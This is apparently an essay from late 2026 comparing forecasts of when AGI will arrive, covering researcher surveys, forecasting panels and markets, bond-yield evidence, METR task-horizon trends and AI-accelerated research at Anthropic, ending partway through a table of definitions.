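About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part in its survey. A reader called lilly, commenting on Grace's summary of the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), argued that researchers who don't worry about AI risk might never have opened the survey and would have answered it differently if they had.

Grace answered this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so most recipients could not have known that the survey included questions about catastrophe. The team offered $50 and sent many reminders to attract people with no special interest in the subject. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, which suggests that few quit because the questions annoyed them. This argument is weaker for the 2022 survey, which only 73% finished.

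Grace also considers the response rate normal. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, and around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Another large survey of AI researchers, published in 2025, got 4%. These comparisons suggest that the team ran the survey competently, but a normal response rate can still produce a biased sample. The team's check on who had not replied is better evidence about bias. Women were about two-thirds as likely to take part as researchers in general. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely, and they expected HLMI sooner than others did. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the group's date slightly earlier.

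The bias critics fear most would come from people who fill in the survey because they care deeply about advanced AI. There can't have been many of them in 2023, since only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human machines would arrive. But this also means that more than nine-tenths of the respondents whose forecasts produced the 2047 date had given the question only limited thought.

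Most of the public dispute has been about risk rather than dates. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the wording of the questions about human extinction tilts the survey towards alarm. Half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more in answer to these questions. The article discussed the survey in the context of effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as a threat to human existence. Grace points out that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. She answers the suspicion that she might want to please her funders, which include Open Philanthropy, by saying that money for such work has been easy to find and that much of it goes to paying respondents to reduce bias. Neither dispute gives much reason to think that the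 forecast dates are too early or too late.

Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts survey, because it draws its names from conferences where those companies now publish less. Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers acknowledge this. These staff see the most advanced systems first, but they also work for companies whose value depends on rapid progress, and many joined because they already believed in it. Including more of them would probably make the survey's forecast dates earlier, but not necessarily more accurate.

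### Whether researchers can forecast

Researchers can know how to build AI systems without knowing when those systems will reach a given level, and studies of forecasting have often found that experts predict their own subject badly. Grace and colleagues accept this, noting that their respondents disagree so widely that most must be far from the truth, whatever it is, and that the wording of questions affects their answers more than it should. They add that the average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate if the errors cancel out.

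Averaging forecasts doesn't remove errors that all point the same way, and there is some evidence of such errors. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. AI experts underestimated progress, though they did better than superforecasters. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. These were short-range forecasts, so people who underestimated progress over 18 months could still be right about 2047 or overestimate progress by then.

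The surveys' own record is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. A good forecaster should move a date later about as often as earlier, because her forecast should already include any change she can foresee. AI Impacts has repeated its survey three times, and the HLMI date has moved earlier each time. But the first move was only one year, and three moves would all go in the same direction by chance one time in four.

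Grace's main defence of the surveys is that guessing is unavoidable. A government that decides to regulate a technology, or to leave it alone, is already acting on a guess about the future. She thinks the rough guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision, though she does not recommend relying on the exact numbers. This is a reasonable case for running the surveys, but it does not establish how much weight a survey forecast of 2042 should have against a forecast from another method.

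The age of the answers is a simpler reason for caution. The researchers behind the 2042 date answered in December 2024, so their forecast was two years old by December 2026. The group's date had moved by five years in the 14 months before they answered, and it may have moved again since. If it has, comparing their answers with the latest statements from AI companies partly means comparing views from two different years.

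### Polls about current methods

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people. About 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

This result does not show that AGI is far away, though commentators sometimes treat it as such a forecast, because respondents were not asked for a date. A researcher could doubt that larger versions of today's systems will be enough and still expect somebody to find the missing idea next year. The answer also depends on what counts as a current approach, so two researchers who expected exactly the same developments over the next decade could give the AAAI opposite answers. For example, when developers began to let models use much more computation while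 answering a question, some observers considered it more scaling and others considered it a new method.

In a small poll from October 2026, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI, including some papers not yet peer-reviewed. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. In total, 66% thought that AGI already existed or would within five years. Only 3.9% thought it impossible.

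Yet 52.4% of the same people said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be. Since 66% and 52.4% add up to more than 100%, at least 18% of respondents held both opinions, most likely because they expected the breakthrough to come soon. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought a breakthrough was needed for artificial superintelligence (a system far better than the best human experts in many fields).

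The poll is too small to give precise figures. The 22.3% represents 23 people, and even with a random sample the true share could easily be eight points higher or lower. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the sample was random, and people with strong feelings about AI may have been more willing to answer. The poll's definition of AGI also explains much of the gap between this result and the 2042 forecast. It doesn't cover physical work or cost, or require AI to beat people at everything, so a researcher could say that AGI exists today and still expect to wait decades for HLMI.

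## Forecasting panels, tournaments and markets

Fewer than a tenth of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human machines would arrive, and none would be rewarded for an accurate forecast. Forecasting panels and tournaments are designed to improve on such surveys. Their organisers choose participants for their expertise or forecasting record, ask them to explain their reasoning, and often repeat the same questions later. Where possible, they also score the answers and reward the most accurate.

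Forecasts of an event that may be decades away are difficult to score. Organisers cannot wait until 2050 to award a prize, and even then people may disagree about whether AGI exists. Some organisers avoid both problems by asking forecasters to predict what other people will say, but this makes the answers harder to interpret.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months on questions about threats to humanity. Hadshar (2023) reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the forecasters refined their answers in teams and could win prizes for good written arguments.

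For long-range questions, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. Someone who can't see those answers should do best by working out what the evidence supports and assuming that the others will do the same. But the method doesn't reward a forecaster who has a good reason to disagree with everyone else.

The question about AGI was whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who helped run the 2012–13 poll, would affirm by a given year that AGI existed. The table gives each group's median answer.

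| Group | People who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27 to 32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12 to 15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

A straight line between the figures for 2050 and 2100 reaches 50% in about 2077 for the superforecasters and about 2056 for the experts. But most of the 169 participants did not answer this question, and some of the experts specialised in nuclear war or disease. There were five AI experts, so their median is one person's answer. Discussion cut the spread of the superforecasters' answers by 42%, while the spread among the AI experts tripled, though in such a small group one person changing their mind could have caused that.

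Another question asked when a single AI system would pass four tests. It would have to:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose it
- answer questions competently across many fields
- solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in no more than 100 hours of play.

The superforecasters' median date for a machine passing all four tests was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. By linear interpolation, the superforecasters gave about a 31% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2060 that AGI exists, so they seem to have thought that a machine could pass all four tests without being an AGI.

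After the tournament, the organisers asked 78 superforecasters directly how likely AGI was by 2070, with no reward for accuracy. The median answer was 13%, whereas the Bostrom figures imply about 42%. The new question used a demanding definition of AGI, which required cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or would change the world just as profoundly. That may explain part of the gap, but the superforecasters' other answers were inconsistent too. About 26% gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072. Their median chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year was 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because the period to 2100 includes the period to 2070.

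The tournament forecasts therefore share some of the researcher surveys' weakness, because the answers depend heavily on the question. The forecasts are also old. Forecasters last updated them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. It is a standing panel of more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and AI company staff, as well as 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and the conditional median of 2050 come from its eighth round of questions, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

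The panel's definition of AGI leaves out physical work but is otherwise strict. A machine would not count if its developer kept it for internal use or if it failed at a single kind of desk job, even if it met every other condition.

The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying their forecasts by the 80% chance that it does gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065. The chance reaches 50% about halfway between those years, in 2057.

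Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it arrives by then, their median year was 2047, so their unconditional chance by 2047 is half of 80%, or about 40%, as well.

Multiplying group medians can give a different answer from the median of the individual forecasts. Suppose three people give AGI a 100%, 80% and 40% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 90%, 20% and 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The two medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each person's own two answers gives 90%, 16% and 20%, with a median of 20%. Multiplying the medians is exact if the people who are surest that AGI will arrive also expect it soonest. That seems likely to be roughly true of the panel, so 2057 is a reasonable estimate, but only the individual answers could confirm it.

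Comparing the panel with the 2022 tournament suggests that superforecasters have changed their minds far more than experts. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance by 2050, and the panel's give about 40% by 2047. The experts' figure for 2050 was 45.5% in the tournament and is about 40% on the panel. Neither group's forecast for the whole century has changed much. The two projects used different people and definitions, and the 2022 expert group was very small, so the slight fall among experts probably means nothing. The superforecasters' figure has nearly doubled, which is harder to dismiss, especially because the panel's definition of AGI is so demanding.

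The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists in the summer of 2025, and again in this round, how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the American statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of human beings. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. A change in who replied can't explain this rise, though it could explain shifts between the AI Impacts surveys.

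In 2026 the experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040. Their median forecasts imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Averages and medians are not fully comparable, but these figures suggest that some experts expect AI to matter as much as agriculture before it meets the panel's definition of AGI.

### Predicting the panel's own verdict

The Institute asked panellists for the chance that more than half of them will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and for the year in which that would happen. The question has a clear answer, so forecasts can be scored, but the year of agreement may differ from the year AGI arrives. A panellist who expects AGI in 2045, and expects colleagues to take five years to accept it, should answer 2050. One who thinks the panel might declare AGI too soon should give an earlier year than the one in which she expects AGI.

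An earlier LEAP question of this kind caused a dispute. In 2025, the Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each as the best match at that date. The average expert said 23% would choose rapid progress. The Institute's report at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and critics on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability.

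The share of a panel that a forecaster expects to judge AI progress rapid can differ greatly from the probability she gives to rapid progress. A panellist who is certain that progress will not be rapid, but expects a quarter of her colleagues to think it was, would answer 25%. Another panellist might give rapid progress a 25% chance and expect the whole panel to choose it if it happens and nobody to choose it otherwise. If the scoring rewards the best average guess, he would also answer 25%. Readers therefore can't tell from that answer how likely either panellist thinks rapid progress is.

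The Institute corrected the wording but defended the design. In 2030 people may disagree about which description fits, so a vote gives the researchers an outcome to score forecasts against. Critics also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, such as AI handling half of all day-long freelance programming jobs, and that respondents had no option for anything slower. The Institute replied that "best match" also covered slower progress.

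*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) avoided the voting problem by asking people for their own probability of each scenario. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030. The 2026 AGI question also avoids the worst of the confusion because it asks for the probability of one event, a majority vote, but it leaves open how long the panel would take to agree.

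### Metaculus and Samotsvety

Metaculus is a website where anyone can publish forecasts without betting. It combines these into a community forecast. Its best-known question on this subject is *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020).

To count as general AI, a single unified system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money betting site, explains that participants can exchange text, images and audio files during the test. The system must also answer expert questions in many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and show general robotic skill by assembling a complicated model car.

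This definition is stricter than the LEAP panel's because it requires robotic skill, so a system that did all desk work but could not handle car parts would fail it. It is also looser, because none of its tests lasts for months. A system could pass them all and still be unable to run a months-long project or do most office jobs.

| Date of the forecast | Community median |
|---|---|
| 2020 | About 50 years away |
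| October 2022 | 2040 |
| December 2024 | 2031 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 |
| Mid-2026 | November 2030 |

The drop of about thirty years between 2020 and October 2022 came before ChatGPT. Since 2024 the date has moved both earlier and later. The forecasting company FutureSearch tracked well-known forecasters over this later period. It found that most of those who changed their dates during 2025 moved them later, as Metaculus did, and that everyone who changed theirs between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

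The range of the forecasts has changed more than the median recently. In October 2025, the middle half of the Metaculus community's probability ran from October 2028 to June 2045. By mid-2026, it ran from March 2028 to October 2036, based on about 1,900 forecasters. The early end moved about seven months earlier and the late end almost nine years earlier, so the main change was that the community considered a long wait less likely.

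Metaculus has an easier question about "weakly general" AI, which requires one system to complete tasks such as solving the mathematics section of a college entrance exam from images and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the forecast for this question was 2050 in early 2020 and had since moved to January 2026. By mid-2026, the forecast was September 2027.

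Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question gave an expected year of about 2036. It differs from the Metaculus forecast partly because an expected year is an average, while Metaculus reports a median. If one trader in five expects AGI in 2080 and the others expect it in 2030, the average is 2040 but the median is 2030. Few people have traded in that market, so its price is weak evidence of wider opinion.

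Metaculus gave a 75% chance of AGI by October 2036, while the LEAP experts' answers imply about 20% by 2039. This gap is far too large to be statistical noise. The different definitions and the wait for a majority vote account for some of it. Self-selection probably contributes too, because people choose which Metaculus questions to answer, and those who expect AGI soon have more reason to answer this one.

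The same concern applies to Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with a strong record. In January 2023, eight of them met to estimate when an AI system would pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% for general knowledge who could consult experts. Samotsvety (2023) reported average chances of 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The published median year, 2041, is the average of the eight forecasters' individual medians, which range from 2034 to 2060. Two late answers raise that average above the middle of the eight, which is 2038.

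Samotsvety's forecasters had spent weeks discussing a long report on AI risk and had experimented with the best AI systems then available. Some still gave weight to base rates such as Laplace's rule, but the group had come to rely more on imagining progress year by year, including the chance of a war over Taiwan. They thought AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely without trouble there. They also warned that their forecasting record came mostly from questions that resolve within a year, and that members who found AI important might have been more eager to take part.

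Samotsvety made this forecast only three months after the 2022 tournament ended, yet it gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, while the tournament's superforecasters gave it 1%. ChatGPT appeared in between, but Samotsvety had already put the chance of AGI within 20 years at 32% in an earlier forecast. Forecasters with good records evidently can disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. A good record also doesn't guarantee accuracy about AI, as Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated recent progress the most.

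### What interest rates imply

A forecaster on Metaculus risks only her reputation, whereas investors lose money if they are wrong. In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates therefore reflect when investors expect transformative AI, and that investors do not expect it soon.

Chow and colleagues used real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation, to judge whether markets expected transformative AI. If people expect AI to make them much richer, an extra dollar will be worth less to them later than it is now, so they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. Lenders can then charge more. People who expect AI to kill them also have less reason to save. Both beliefs should raise real rates, but rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that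 period or markets were badly underestimating it.

A standard formula in economics shows the size of the effect:

r = ρ + δ + γg.

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, δ is 0, γ is 1 and g is 2%, then r is 3%.

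If investors were certain that AGI would arrive in ten years and raise growth to 10% for the following twenty, average growth over the thirty years would be 7.3%, and the rate on a thirty-year bond should be about 8.3%. The effect is much smaller if they are unsure. A bond's price reflects its average value across possible futures, and its payout is worth most in futures where people are relatively poor, so the slow-growth futures affect the price most. With an even chance of the AGI boom, the rate would be about 4.7%, and with a one-in-four chance only 3.7%. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors were not confident of an AI boom, but weak evidence that they gave it no serious chance.

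Some critics doubted that people who expected extinction would borrow and spend. Savings are useful only to people who survive, so a sensible person might plan for survival. But the argument requires only that many people save a little less because they might not live to enjoy the money.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". A tenfold increase in the goods people already have would make another dollar nearly worthless to them, but new goods could make it more valuable. If people expected AI to produce a treatment for ageing in 2045, they might save more to afford it, and interest rates would fall. People who expected AI to take their jobs might also save more.

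In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) compared yields on US government bonds before and after major model releases by five AI companies in 2023 and 2024. If the releases had made investors expect a boom or a catastrophe, yields should have risen. On average, yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days.

In a simplified version of the model, the fall in bond yields implies that a typical release either lowered investors' expectations of growth or cut the yearly chance they gave to "doom" or "bliss" by about 0.13 percentage points. Bliss, meaning growth so fast that scarcity ends, has the same effect on bond prices as doom, because money stops mattering in both cases.

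These results are hard to accept at face value. Over the 15 release dates in the average, cuts of that size would lower the yearly chance of doom or bliss by about two percentage points in total. Unless other news raised the chance again between releases, investors must have put it at 2% or more at the start of 2023, which amounts to at least about 45% over thirty years. It seems more likely that unrelated economic news moved bond yields around some of those dates. Andrews and Farboodi's significance test depends on the release dates being as good as random.

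By 2026 there was better evidence about another possible explanation for low rates, that people may expect powerful AI without expecting a boom. Karger and colleagues, including Halperin, surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but US growth of only 2.5% a year. The economists expected growth close to past trends partly because they thought firms adopt new technology slowly and infrastructure shortages could hold it back. Even if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the economists expected growth of just 3.5% a year by 2050.

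Metaculus forecasters expect faster growth after AGI than the economists do. Their median for average world growth five years after AGI was 7.4% a year, though only 35 people had answered. With γ at 1 in the formula, raising growth from 2% to 7.4% adds 5.4 percentage points to the interest rate once the faster growth begins, while raising it to the economists' 3.5% adds only 1.5. Investors who shared the economists' view could therefore be sure that AGI would arrive by 2035 and still accept a fairly low return on a thirty-year bond.

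## What the measured progress of AI systems implies for the dates

Bond yields and growth forecasts reflect what investors and economists expect AI to do to the economy, but they are only indirect evidence of what AI can do. Many forecasters who expect AGI by about 2030 rely instead on tests of AI systems. Others who know about the same tests still give dates near mid-century. The LEAP experts' conditional median, for example, is 2050.

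### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known test measures how long a task an AI agent can complete. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that an AI system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

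1. METR assembles more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a computer can score.
2. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For the rest, it estimates the time.
3. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve to the agent's results and finds the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%.

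The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵇ],

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks but reaches 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. The horizon measures difficulty and not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

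METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks soon became too easy, and when METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, the newest models already failed relatively few of them. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

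### From hours to months

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It has grown faster since 2024. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), Kokotajlo estimated the current doubling time at four months and Lifland at four and a half. All three work at the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*.

Suppose the best model had a horizon of 16 hours in May 2026. A working month is about 160 hours, ten times as long, so reaching it would take log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings. If each doubling takes four months, that is about 13 months. The table repeats the calculation for a working year and for slower growth.

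| Doubling time | Horizon of a working month (160 hours) | Horizon of a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 7 months | April 2028 | June 2030 |
| 12 months | September 2029 | May 2033 |

Even in the slowest row, AI agents complete half of all month-long tasks before 2030. This is the simplest reason so many forecasters now expect AGI long before 2045.

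The dates depend little on the starting horizon. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer than METR's on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on typical tasks inside AI companies. Starting with a horizon one-third as long delays every date in the top row by only six months.

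A slower growth rate would matter much more. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that growth on real work is slower, using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied, and Naam thinks the gap is widening. Redwood Research found a gap that did not seem to be growing rapidly. Four months allows only one doubling on the fast trend, so Naam's comparison is thin evidence about long-run growth, but it is still valuable because the people in his data were doing their jobs, not taking a test.

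### From month-long tasks to AGI

METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. Its human testers resemble new hires, who are slower than colleagues who know the project. Its tasks have clear instructions and scores, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade. A forecaster who treats a month-long or year-long horizon as AGI therefore has to assume several things:

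- The trend continues well beyond the range that anyone has measured.
- Other kinds of work catch up with software. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A field with a horizon a thousand times shorter is ten doublings behind, or more than three years at the fast rate and nearly six at the slower one.
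- AI copes with messy work as well as with tidy tasks.
- A system that succeeds half the time soon becomes reliable.
- Some particular horizon is equivalent to human ability.

The AI Futures Project is also unsure about the last assumption. In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would be.

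In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested 41 language models on more ordinary work, using text-based tasks from across the US economy. They asked experienced workers whether a manager would accept each result without edits. Success depended little on task length. Their fitted curve for all the models together gives a success rate of about 63% on one-hour tasks, 57% on ten-hour tasks and 50% on 100-hour tasks. By METR's definition that is a horizon of 100 hours, even though the models failed more than a third of the one-hour tasks.

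The same data can make progress look very fast or fairly slow, depending on the measure. The task length at which models reach a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's trend, but the failure rate takes 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. The measures differ because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. Doubling a task's length lowers success by only about two percentage points, so a small improvement is enough to double the length of task that models can complete at a given success rate.

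If these trends continue, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030. They consider this a fast scenario, because growth in computation and progress in algorithms may slow. Stricter standards of reliability give later dates. The best models failed about 30% of 1.5-hour tasks in the third quarter of 2025. If that rate halves every two and a half years, it will reach 1% around 2038 and 0.1% around 2046. Few human workers would meet the 0.1% standard, and the data end before the faster progress of 2026, so 2046 is probably too late even for someone who wants very reliable machines.

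### The speed-up at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their main estimate that, since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its version of Epoch AI's capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

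The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't check the estimate properly, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average, but progress had only doubled. Either they were exaggerating or research depends heavily on things besides their labour, such as computers for experiments.

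If somebody had expected AGI around 2050, a steady pace 1.9 times the old one would cut the remaining 24 years to about 13 and move the date to 2039. A pace 1.4 times the old one would cut them to 17 and move the date to 2043. Even a steady doubling would not bring the date forward to 2027. Dates in the next few years require AGI to have been fairly close already, or the pace to keep rising as AI takes over more of the research.

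The AI Futures Project expects the measured capabilities of AI systems to keep rising. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

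Lifland and colleagues get a date in the second half of 2027 by extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending staff's own estimates of their productivity gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the simulated histories that match METR's estimate. These methods depend heavily on data from one company, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Under three months earlier, the model had also given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR went on to report. The group called their attempt to explain the miss "highly preliminary".

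Others who took METR's findings seriously changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, and said he would not be shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought METR's report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

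### Four forecasts and their definitions

Two founders of Google DeepMind also give early dates. In November, Shane Legg gave a provisional estimate of a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). By this he means an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported in October that Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years.

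| Forecaster | Milestone | What it requires | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | Replaces all of an AI company's human researchers | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | Matches a typical person's cognitive abilities | 65% before 2028 |
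| Hassabis | AGI | Has the full range of human cognitive abilities | October 2028 to October 2029 |

Legg's milestone is by far the easiest of the last three, yet his 65% is no higher than the top of the AI Futures Project's range for AI beating the best experts. Hassabis's milestone requires more originality than most people have. He has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what was known in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

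The AI Futures Project expects automated research to lead quickly from the first milestone to the second. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this depends on the "generation time", the time one AI system needs to produce the next. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into a year. If training and testing always take at least a month, there will be at most twelve generations a year, however capable the systems become. Ord also shows that progress can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time, as happens when capability A grows at the rate A log A. His argument allows for enormous progress in 2027, but a model whose curve goes to infinity omits the minimum time that each generation takes.

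### Work that is easy to check

Other measurements from 2026 show fast progress too, though more on some kinds of work than on others. OSWorld 2.0 tests how well AI agents do ordinary computer tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The time per task fell by nearly half and the failure rate by only a fifth.

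In mathematics, AI now does more than match professionals. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult problems, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. AI can therefore do more than repeat what people already know. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof step by step and a system can learn from millions of checked attempts.

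### Research judgement and everyday work

The case for 2027 depends on AI that can decide which research is worth doing. Lifland and colleagues infer this ability from the pace of progress rather than testing it directly. In the simulated histories that match METR's estimate, AI typically had the research judgement of a median human researcher by September 2026. According to The Indian Express, METR found human researchers still in control at Anthropic, using AI largely as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. If AI's judgement lags behind its coding, it could still speed up research wherever experiments are quick and cheap, but people would have to choose the direction when a result takes months or nobody agrees on how to measure success.

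On everyday work, AI does worse than its test scores suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that top its capabilities index. METR had earlier found a similar gap. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Forecasters who expect this gap to close as quickly as earlier ones give early dates, and those who think closing it requires a new idea have reason to give later ones. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, thought in February that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue or accelerate dramatically.

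### Which definitions could still give 2045

Some forecasts would still give late dates for AGI even if AI's cognitive abilities improved as fast as the most confident forecasters expect. For example, a system could arrive in 2030 that does every kind of desk work better than nearly all professionals but still can't change a boiler valve.

| Target | What would still have to happen | Could it take until 2045? |
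|---|---|---|
| Legg's minimal AGI | Nothing | No |
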